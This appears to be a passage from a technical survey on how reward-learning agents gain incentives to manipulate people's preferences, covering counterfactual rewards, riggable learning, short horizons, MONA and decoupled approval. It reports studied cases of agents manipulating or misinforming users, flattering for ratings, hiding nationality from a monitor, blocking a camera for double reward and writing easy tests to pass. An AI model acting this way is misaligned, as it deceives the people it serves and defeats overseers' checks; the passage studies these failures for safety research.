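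Holtman fixes the maintenance problem by adding a penalty to the reward function, which requires the designer to anticipate the problem. An assistant that also judges future outcomes by present preferences might spend a student's savings on equipment for a hobby it could have predicted they would drop. Some objectives are designed to avoid this by tracking how a person's preferences would have changed without the assistant's influence, but they require an account of those changes.

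### Preferences that rest on beliefs

Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. A helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often if Alice enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health.

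When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they judge partly by where each clip seems to be heading, but standard reward learning assumes that they judge only what the clip contains. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when people compare single steps from the same starting point and there is unlimited data, the method learns how promising people find each state and treats this as the reward. This holds even if people's expectations are wrong.

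Mixing means and ends even slightly can ruin the result. In one example, an agent moves between a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. Each attempt to move from the waiting state to the stepping stone succeeds with a small probability ε. The agent can then move to the goal, after which it must return to the waiting state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1, because people see it as progress, then staying there earns 5 per step by this reward, while going round earns about 1.03. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

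This happens when the goal is hard to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that other researchers trained with a learned reward on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward gives credit for each short success, the therapist can keep earning credit by never moving on to the longer exercises, whereas a cured patient would leave and the credit would stop.

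In these cases people are right about what leads to the goal. Suppose instead that Alice drinks celery juice every morning because she wrongly believes that it prevents her migraines. If the frozen reward function contains only her wish for fewer migraines, an agent that predicts accurately will drop the juice and look for something that works. If it contains the juice itself, the agent will keep supplying juice. The agent would also get less reward if it told Alice the truth, because she would stop drinking the juice. Her behaviour again gives the agent a reason to influence her, this time by keeping her misinformed. Measuring her preferences again will help only after she has learned the truth some other way.

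Carroll and colleagues mention one possible solution: scoring outcomes as the person would if their beliefs were correct. For Alice, designers would have to separate her wish for fewer migraines from her taste for juice, using choices that reflect both. Marklund and colleagues think future systems may get better at this, but perfect separation may be too difficult.

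## Learning from the feedback an uninfluenced person would have given

Nina's assistant gained by putting her off flowers because its objective scored all six months by what she wanted at the start. Another kind of objective allows for only those changes in her preferences that would have happened without the assistant's influence. It scores the first two months by her taste for vegetables and the last four by the taste for flowers she would have developed if the assistant had left her alone. If Nina does the planting, leaving her alone brings 60 points under this objective. Putting her off flowers brings only 16, because the last four months of vegetables score nothing and the neglected weeding still subtracts 4.

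*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) illustrates the idea with an envelope. If someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function they put in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't change its target. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. The instruction can also refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that doesn't change what would otherwise have been there.

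### Acting in one world, scoring by another

Everitt and colleagues describe a design of this kind, which they call a counterfactual reward function. The designers fix a harmless policy, π_safe, whose choice is a problem in its own right. The agent then considers two worlds with the same starting point. In the actual world it follows some candidate policy π, and in the hypothetical world it follows π_safe. Let S_t be the state of the actual world at time t, and let Θ̃_t be the reward function that the person's feedback would have produced by then in the hypothetical world. At time k, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected value of

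R(S_{k+1}; Θ̃_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ̃_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ̃_m).

To evaluate a policy, the agent first simulates the actual future under that policy. It infers what the person is like from everything it has seen and simulated, then predicts what feedback they would have given under π_safe. Finally, it scores the simulated states by the reward functions that would result from that feedback.

The causal diagram has two copies of most nodes, one for the real world and one for the hypothetical world. No arrow leads from the agent's real actions to the hypothetical copies, so the agent can't raise its score by changing Θ̃. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, π_safe might walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that its reward function would have favoured diamonds if it had followed π_safe, so it gathers diamonds.

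The agent can also prepare for people to change their minds. If it predicts that they would have come to prefer electric cars without its influence, it has a reason to maintain the electric-car machinery that Holtman's factory agent neglected.

Carroll and colleagues analyse a close relative, which scores the action at time t by

Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | the agent does nothing) R(a_t; θ).

This objective averages over the cognitive states the person might have been in without the agent. It mostly lets Bob recover if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. With the earlier numbers, the best policy shows him one more conspiracy theory, worth 100 by his present outlook, and then stops, because from the next step the objective uses the outlook he would have recovered without the system. It doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant, he would have kept dreaming of being a poet,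 so the objective still rewards making him a poet and keeping him one.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues ask more generally when an agent can manipulate the process by which it learns its goal. In their model, h is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. Given h, a learning process ρ assigns each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ). An environment μ determines how likely each observation is after each action, and ξ is the agent's prior belief about which environment it is in.

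The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η links environments to reward functions so that, for every R and h,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The right reward function depends only on which world the agent is in, and the agent uses the history only to find out which world that is.

The weaker property concerns averages. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R, the average of the reward functions that remain possible after h. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history h′, the expected value

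Σ_h P(h | h′, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent may expect to learn something, but it can't expect to push the result in a direction of its choice. Every uninfluenceable process has this property, because someone who updates beliefs correctly can't expect evidence to move them one way rather than the other. Commenting on Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with medical trials: an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that affects no individual patient, and an unriggable one is like a treatment whose average effect is zero.

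In the paper's main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is easier, so the banker function R_B gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function R_D gives 1. The child's beliefs about its parents determine whether it can manipulate this process.

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
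|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If all four combinations are equally likely, no such fact exists. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of R_B, while a child who asks the father becomes certain of R_D. η would have to assign both R_B and R_D to that world, which is a contradiction.

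In the riggable case, the child picks its career by picking which parent to ask, and it will give up reward to do so. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 that way and only 1 by asking the father. Yet under either reward function taken alone, asking the father would have been better. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of sure loss under a suitable reassignment of the reward functions it might learn.

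A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a grimmer version. An agent can offer someone heroin or administer it without asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and the agent learns a reward function that gives −1 for administering the drug and 1 for asking. If it administers the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a function that gives 5 for administering and 7 for asking. Asking is better under both functions, but the agent administers the drug because it gets a reward of 5 for doing so and only 1 for asking.

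Small additions can make a sound learning process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a password. Letting the bot ask users for the password is harmless, but if it can send any message, it can earn reward by telling them the password. Checking whom to believe can also make rigging possible. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI system meets two guards, one honest and one a liar, and wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. If it must immediately ask a guard at random and accept the answer, it can't rig the process, though it may learn from the liar. If it first works out which guard is honest, it has time to take control of that guard, or it can stop just before it is certain and never ask.

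### What the agents did in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example with Q-learning on a small grid. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The ordinary agent gives both reward functions equal weight until it asks a parent. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received under a default policy of walking straight to the mother. The table shows average total reward under the policies the agents learned.

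| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own standard | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
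| Agreement, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother would say "banker", the ordinary agent wastes four turns getting an answer it could have predicted, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking, because not asking leaves it with half of the banker's 10 points, which is more than the 1 point it would get for a doctor.

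The experiment shows how these failures arise, but it can't show that the counterfactual agent learns the right goal. The mother's answer counts as correct because the default policy visits her, so the comparison measures both agents against the counterfactual agent's standard. The hypothetical world is also easy for that agent to predict, because it consists of one walk and one answer.

### Manipulation without rigging

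The process in the third row of the table is unriggable but still goes wrong. The agent can't make "banker" more likely, but it can choose the nearer parent, and it ends up with the wrong goal half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues also give a sharper example. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its reward function normally favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that reverses the reward function, but not the side, whichever way the coin lands. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses the switch, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Similarly, *Uninfluenceable agents* describes an agent that can either wait for a person to choose between two equally likely goals or pick one at random. If waiting is slow, the agent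 has a reason to pick at random.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that this kind of balance is fragile, because a stray piece of evidence, such as a parent's diary, would upset it. Suppose the diary shows that the mother has an 80% chance of saying "doctor". Asking her is now worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the child can rig the outcome by asking the father. If a single underlying fact determined both answers, the diary would change the forecast for both parents equally. The post's example is a ghost with fixed views on careers who possesses whichever parent the child asks.

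Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same expected rewards and the same best policies, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. For example, the chess process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent believes that a hidden fact fixes the reward function and that the coin lands differently depending on whether the agent presses the switch. An agent with this strange belief satisfies the definition but still presses the switch. Uninfluenceability therefore protects people only if the agent has realistic beliefs about what its actions affect.

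### Learning a fixed true preference directly

A second way to build an uninfluenceable process is to assume that the person has a true reward function, Θ*, which never changes, and to treat everything they say or do as evidence about it. The agent updates by Bayes' rule:

P(Θ* | data) ∝ P(Θ*) × P(data | Θ*, the agent's actions).

A direct learning agent scores each possible future by the beliefs about Θ* it would hold at the end of that future. Everitt and colleagues warn against the easy mistake of scoring futures by the agent's current best guess, which would make the agent TI-ignoring. When implemented correctly, direct learning gives the agent a reason to seek correction. In the gridworld, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible.

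The weak point is the likelihood, the last factor in the formula, which describes how feedback arises from true preferences. The agent never observes Θ*, so it can't learn this relationship from data, and the designer has to supply it. Designers commonly assume that people usually, but not always, do what best serves their preferences. Feedback from a drugged or deceived person may not fit that pattern, and an agent with the wrong model may take it as sincere. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even methods that model people's uncertainty and mistakes have assumed that the way a person acts stays fixed over time.

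Counterfactual reward functions avoid part of this problem because their target is feedback, which the agent can observe. If the agent can learn the process that produces a person's feedback, and that process works the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds, the agent can estimate what the person would have said. Everitt and colleagues' algorithm still infers Θ*, but only to predict feedback.

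Direct learning also needs Θ* to exist. In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable agents*, one commenter argues that people construct their ultimate values through reflection rather than starting out with settled ones, so an agent that looks for them in past behaviour will learn the wrong values. Another replies that the values are already implicit in how the brain works. Each position seems plausible for some values. Nina probably already has a preference about this month's planting, but she may have no settled view on how the world should look in a thousand years. The counterfactual approach has the same difficulty because, as the post's author remarks in the same discussion, answers to such large questions vary much more with the details of the hypothetical situation.

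### What the agent still gains from people

Neither method removes the agent's reason to gather information. The person's real feedback is evidence about Θ* or about what they would have said, and better evidence leads to better choices. Everitt and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, but they mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The person's own dislike of interrogation may not be enough to prevent it. Suppose an assistant thinks an uninfluenced Nina would have been equally likely to want either of two gardens, and the right one scores 60 points and the wrong one 0. Guessing scores 30 on average. If an intrusive interrogation would reveal which garden she would have wanted, and Nina would score the interrogation itself at −20, then interrogating her scores 60 − 20 = 40, which is more than guessing.

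An uninfluenceable learning process can still give an agent a goal that rewards manipulation. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Holtman imagines an agent whose reward function always counts the teacher's smiles. Nothing can influence this goal, so the process counts as uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong reason to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. Holtman concludes that the definition of uninfluenceability needs further constraints that separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment.

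A related problem arises when the person changes their mind. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore an update that the person would not have made under π_safe. The person may be glad of the change. Suppose the assistant recommends a cookbook that leads Nina to want herbs from month three. The hypothetical Nina never saw the book and wants flowers, so four months of herbs score nothing, where flowers would score 40. If Nina plants what she likes, and the assistant can talk her back into flowers for a penalty of 4, it gains 36 by doing so. The guarantee that the agent has an incentive only to gain information depends on the privacy assumption, which fails when Nina does the planting. The objective then gives the assistant a reason to make the real Nina resemble the hypothetical one. Even where it doesn't lead to manipulation, Carroll and colleagues object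 that such an objective gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway.

All of this depends on predicting what feedback a person would have given without the agent's influence. If someone has used an assistant every day for years, the assistant may have little evidence of what they would be like without it, and errors in its predictions become errors in its goal. Armstrong and colleagues add that designers would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" rigorously in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

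Everitt and colleagues propose a fallback in case the predictions go wrong. The agent can be TI-ignoring about its learning process, so that it gains nothing by protecting that process. If the hypothetical Nina turns out to be a poor guide, the users can then replace the process with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent will again judge future outcomes by present preferences.

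## Shortening the planning horizon

Counterfactual objectives need a prediction of what a person would have wanted without the agent. Another approach avoids that prediction by leaving the future out of the score. At each step t, the agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

R(a_t; θ_t),

and later steps count for nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this myopic reward.

An agent that counts only the current step gains nothing from changing a person's preferences. The current preferences, θ_t, are already settled when it acts, and the altered ones, θ_{t+1}, are used to score only the next step, which it ignores. Suppose Nina does the planting and her assistant counts only the present month. Leaving her alone scores 10, while putting her off flowers scores 6 because the weeding is neglected. The assistant leaves her alone, this month and every month after. But it also gains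 nothing from sowing a crop that will ripen next month.

### Three effects of the horizon

Carroll and colleagues identify three ways in which the horizon affects influence:

- **Availability.** If a kind of influence takes N steps, an agent trained with a shorter horizon can't carry it out. This rules out slow manipulation, but also the patient teaching of a difficult idea.
- **Repayment.** Influence often costs reward at first, and a short horizon may end before the agent recovers the cost.
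- **Visible harm.** Some influence pays at first and does damage later, and a short horizon keeps the damage out of the score.

One of their examples shows all three effects. The agent needs two steps to change a person's preferences and loses 10 points in each. Over the following steps it earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step.

| Horizon | Total from trying to influence | Total from doing nothing | Result |
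|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Influence is not yet possible |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Influence is possible but doesn't pay |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Influence still doesn't pay |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence pays |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence still pays |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Influence no longer pays |

A designer with a ten-step horizon could remove this incentive by cutting the horizon to five or by extending it to sixteen. This helps explain why some researchers have recommended shorter horizons and others longer ones. A real system can influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds, so a change that removes one incentive may create another.

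### Why long horizons tend to favour influence

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences the person holds at that step. In the theorem's setting, the environment is deterministic and the person starts with preferences θ. These change to θ′ only if the agent takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and the change is permanent.

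Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation s and preferences θ. Let s_0 be the starting situation, s′ the situation just after the influence, and Π_0 the set of policies that never alter the preferences. If some policy π and some ε > 0 satisfy

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max_{π_0 ∈ Π_0} r̄(π_0, s_0, θ) > ε,

then for a sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences the person. In words, if the altered person can yield a higher average reward than the original person ever could, a long enough horizon makes altering them worthwhile.

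The proof works because the loss from influencing someone is limited, while the gain keeps growing with the horizon. Suppose Bob's conversion is permanent, but he minds it ten times as much as before and scores it at −1,000. Each later step still brings 100 instead of 10, so converting him gives a higher total once the horizon reaches 13 steps. If the original Bob objected even more strongly, the system would still override his objection, but only at a longer horizon.

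The theorem applies equally to Diana's personal trainer, so it doesn't imply that the influence is bad. It also doesn't apply when the altered person yields less reward in the long run.

### Clickbait

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can show news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better response at first but leaves users disillusioned with the service. Suppose a trusting user's response is worth 8 for clickbait and 5 for news. A disillusioned user's is worth 0 for clickbait and 1 for news, and trust never returns.

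With a one-step horizon, the recommender shows clickbait because it earns a reward of 8, compared with 5 for news. This leaves the user disillusioned, and the recommender can then earn only 1 per step. Over ten steps it earns 8 + 9 = 17, whereas showing news throughout would have earned 50.

With a two-step horizon, clickbait followed by news earns 8 + 1 = 9, and news followed by clickbait earns 5 + 8 = 13, so the recommender shows news first. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, clickbait is always planned for the next step and never shown. If its plan accounts for the interaction being about to end, it shows clickbait at the last step, when there is no later reward to lose.

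Judging recommendations by the user's original preferences makes this case worse. Clickbait is worth 8 every time under those preferences, so the best policy is to show it forever. The best policy is the same if the recommender uses the preferences the user would have had without clickbait. Neither objective accounts for the user's disillusionment, which is the evidence of harm.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. But they warn that a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to addict users.

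### Using approval to supply foresight

Approval feedback is a person's judgement of how good a proposed action is, including its long-term consequences. It lets an agent with a short horizon do useful long-term work. For example, an overseer who knows about gardening can approve of sowing today, so Nina's assistant sows even though next month's harvest doesn't count toward its score.

This is the idea behind MONA, the training method mentioned earlier, which Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. Its name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step i, it favours the action with the highest value of

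r_i^I + r_i^A,

where r_i^I is the immediate reward and r_i^A is the overseer's approval. The agent gains from a long-term plan only if the overseer can see the merit of each step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let later rewards reinforce earlier actions.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were too simple to catch bad code. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA it earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

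In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and swapping the labels did not affect its performance.

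The third environment was a gridworld in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for double the reward, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

These results show that the method can remove gains that depend on several coordinated steps. They are less direct evidence about manipulation because none of the environments included a person whose preferences could change.

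### What makes approval safe, and what it costs

The overseer has to judge whether an action looks promising without seeing how it turns out. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden signals came back because summaries that leaked nationality led to more accurate decisions and so won more approval. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the leak and correctly forecast a high reward. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues are also wary of ratings that people give after seeing the consequences.

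Approval that ignores outcomes limits the agent to plans that the overseer can appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. They therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose tricks developers could still detect and correct, and proposed it for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

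A designer can recover some performance by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead before it relies on approval. In the gridworld, agents with less accurate approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they returned to the camera trick when the horizon was too long. Even with very inaccurate approval, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without the trick.

Good approval may be hard to produce. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduced the gridworld result. The agent cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA with ideal approval, which was calculated from the correct behaviour. Heath then ran small trials in which a trained model supplied the approval. In the best version, the agent still never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.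 An agent that rarely completes its task has few chances to cheat, so that trial is weak evidence that MONA prevents cheating when approval is learned.

### Manipulation that pays at once

A short horizon does not prevent manipulation that earns reward within a single step. For example, if each step is one reply, a chatbot can flatter the user and immediately be rewarded with a high rating. Rewards based on approval have the same weakness, and Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent explain its proposed action can make the problem worse.

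Much chatbot training already has this problem, because people rate single replies. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for well-being, argues that such ratings favour agreement and validation even when a user would be better off with some discomfort or disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found a cruder example in a model trained partly to win "Love" reactions from users. Users had often given these reactions to messages that ended with phrases like "bye, sending love!", so the model began to overuse such phrases. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the more aggressively trained version, which sometimes repeated the word over and over.

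Smaller steps can help because they are easier to check and leave less room to complete a trick within one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. But a single misleading sentence may be enough to change someone's mind. Some researchers try to protect the feedback itself, for example by asking for approval of an action sampled independently of the one the agent takes.

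### How long-term incentives can return

A system that optimises only one step ahead may still behave as if it had a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that shows whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The length of the session depends partly on which videos the recommender shows later. Each time the company retrains the predictor on data from the latest recommender, the new choices take that recommender's behaviour into account. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining converges on the policy that reinforcement learning over the whole session would find. In practice, prediction errors, changing users and filters that add variety may weaken the effect.

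Selecting among several models can also restore long-term incentives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next. Cooperation stands for any investment in the future, such as changing a user's tastes. An agent that learns only from its present reward should defect, and under ordinary training the agents did.

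Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still learned only from its present reward. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to score better than a habitual defector when the agents are compared. A company that tries several recommenders and keeps the one with the most engaged users could select for influence in the same way.

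Agents can learn to cooperate without selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning agents set to ignore all future reward still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because their current and previous moves were usually the same, the learning rule credited cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had produced.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the models among separate copies of the environment, so that one model's investment would benefit the next model to arrive. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but didn't work well for the news recommender.

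## Decoupled approval: judging an action other than the one taken

Even with a short horizon, an action can immediately raise its own rating, as a flattering reply can, because the person rates the action after being affected by it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a way to keep an action from influencing its own rating. The agent takes one action but asks for approval of another, drawn independently, and learns only from the feedback on that second action.

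### Asking before acting, and asking about something else

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work in the *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of a personal assistant that sometimes asks how satisfied its user is, saves the answer in a file and trains on the file. If the assistant overwrites the file with top marks, it gets top marks for doing so. But if it had asked the user before overwriting the file, the user would probably have said no.

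The simplest remedy is therefore to have a person score each action the agent proposes before the agent takes it. Even a tampering action then gets an honest score, because it hasn't happened yet. But the agent has to wait for a person at every step, even when it is only exploring, which Uesato and colleagues consider impractical. Decoupling lets the person give feedback even after the agent has acted.

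The scores are approval feedback, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. A score is honest if the agent has not corrupted it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines honest feedback for a personal assistant by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation.

### The algorithm and the proof

The main version adapts the policy gradient, a standard training method. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, which determine the probability π_θ(a | s) of taking action a in situation s. Each round of training has five steps:

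1. The agent observes the situation s.
2. It draws an action a to take and, independently, an action k to ask about, both with the probabilities π_θ(· | s).
3. It takes a, which leads to a new situation s′.
4. It receives a score d̃ for k. The honest score would be δ(s, k), but something in s′ may have corrupted it.
5. It changes θ by α d̃ ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s), where α is a small step size.

Moving θ along the gradient in the last step makes k more likely, so a high score makes the agent choose k more often. The action it took, a, doesn't appear in the update. If k were always the same as a, this would be ordinary training on approval.

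Uesato and colleagues prove that corruption does no harm on average if it adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. Call this amount c_{s′}. It can depend on the action taken, through s′, but not on k. The score is then d̃ = δ(s, k) + c_{s′}, and the expected update, leaving out α, is

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_{s′} ∇ log π(k | s)].

The first term is the update that honest scores would produce. Because a and k are independent, the second term splits into a product:

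E[c_{s′}] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The second factor is zero:

Σ_k π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ_k π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The last steps hold because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever θ is, so a bonus that goes equally to every action can't make any of them more likely. In ordinary training, the same sampled action determines the corruption and gets the credit, so the product doesn't split into separate factors and the tampering action keeps its bonus.

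Suppose a chatbot can help or flatter. Helping merits a score of 1 and flattering merits 0, but flattery puts the user in such a good mood that it adds 5 to whatever rating follows. Ordinary training sees 1 for helping and 5 for flattering, so it teaches the chatbot to flatter. Decoupled training can produce four combinations:

| Action taken | Action asked about | Honest score | Score received |
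|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | 1 | 1 |
| Help | Flatter | 0 | 0 |
| Flatter | Help | 1 | 6 |
| Flatter | Flatter | 0 | 5 |

If the chatbot takes each action half the time, approval averages (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 for questions about helping and (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 for questions about flattering. Both averages are 2.5 too high, but the difference between them is still 1, as it would be with honest answers, so the chatbot learns to help.

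The proof covers only the average update. A single update can still be heavily corrupted, which makes learning noisier. The agent also has no incentive to avoid corruption, so it may still flatter by accident or while exploring.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the two actions independently isn't enough here, because how often the agent picks each action changes during training. Suppose the chatbot flatters 90% of the time in the first phase of training and 10% of the time in a second phase of equal length.

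| | Questions about helping | Questions about flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the first phase | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Average score in the second phase | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average over all questions | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Average with both phases weighted equally | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Helping scores one point higher than flattering in each phase. But across all the questions, flattering scores higher, because the chatbot asks about it mostly in the phase when frequent flattery inflates every score.

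The correction divides each update by the probability of asking that question, so that rare questions count as much as common ones. The policy-gradient version already does this, because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences between the honest scores, again assuming that corruption is the same for every question.

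They tested the method in a tiny environment with two actions. One action deserves a score of 1, and the other deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. With the correction, the estimates favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none under ordinary approval training.

This failure matters for the causal analysis of incentives because it occurs even though the action the agent asks about has no effect on the corruption. That action and the corruption become correlated only because the same changing policy produces both the question and the action taken. Two algorithms can therefore learn opposite behaviour from the same kind of feedback. Uesato and colleagues conclude that researchers need to study the learning algorithm itself, since the feedback function alone doesn't determine what the algorithm will optimise.

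### When ratings change unevenly

Now suppose flattery makes the user like flattery rather than improving their general mood, so it adds 5 only to ratings of flattery. The four scores in the chatbot example become 1, 0, 1 and 5. Questions about helping average 1 and questions about flattering average 2.5, so decoupled training now teaches the chatbot to flatter. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

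How badly this turns out depends on how often the chatbot already flatters. If it flatters with probability p, flattering scores 5p on average while helping scores 1. Decoupled training discourages flattery when p is below 0.2 and reinforces it when p is above 0.2, whereas ordinary training reinforces it at any p. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee might hold when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof to future work. Such a guarantee would help more against an obscure trick that an agent rarely tries than against flattery in a chatbot that flatters often before this training begins.

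A real change in a user's preferences usually affects the ratings of some actions more than others. Uesato and colleagues begin with an assistant that could make its user easier to satisfy, either by making them more inclined to give high ratings or by giving them preferences that follow simple rules. The first change would raise every action's rating by about the same amount, although on a five-star scale an action that already earns five stars can't gain any more. The second would raise some ratings and lower others.

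Bob's original preferences give 10 to doing nothing and −100 to conspiracy theories, and his altered preferences give −100 and 100. Suppose each round starts with his original preferences and he answers the question after the system has acted. If the system shows conspiracy theories half the time, his ratings average (10 − 100)/2 = −45 for doing nothing and (−100 + 100)/2 = 0 for conspiracy theories. Decoupled training then teaches the system to convert him. It would avoid this only if the system started out showing conspiracy theories less than about 35% of the time.

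If the system asked Bob before acting, he would object based on his original preferences. But if one exploratory post permanently changed those preferences, he would answer every later question based on the new ones. The guarantee therefore covers changes in how generously people rate, but not most changes in what they want.

### Experiments with movable feedback

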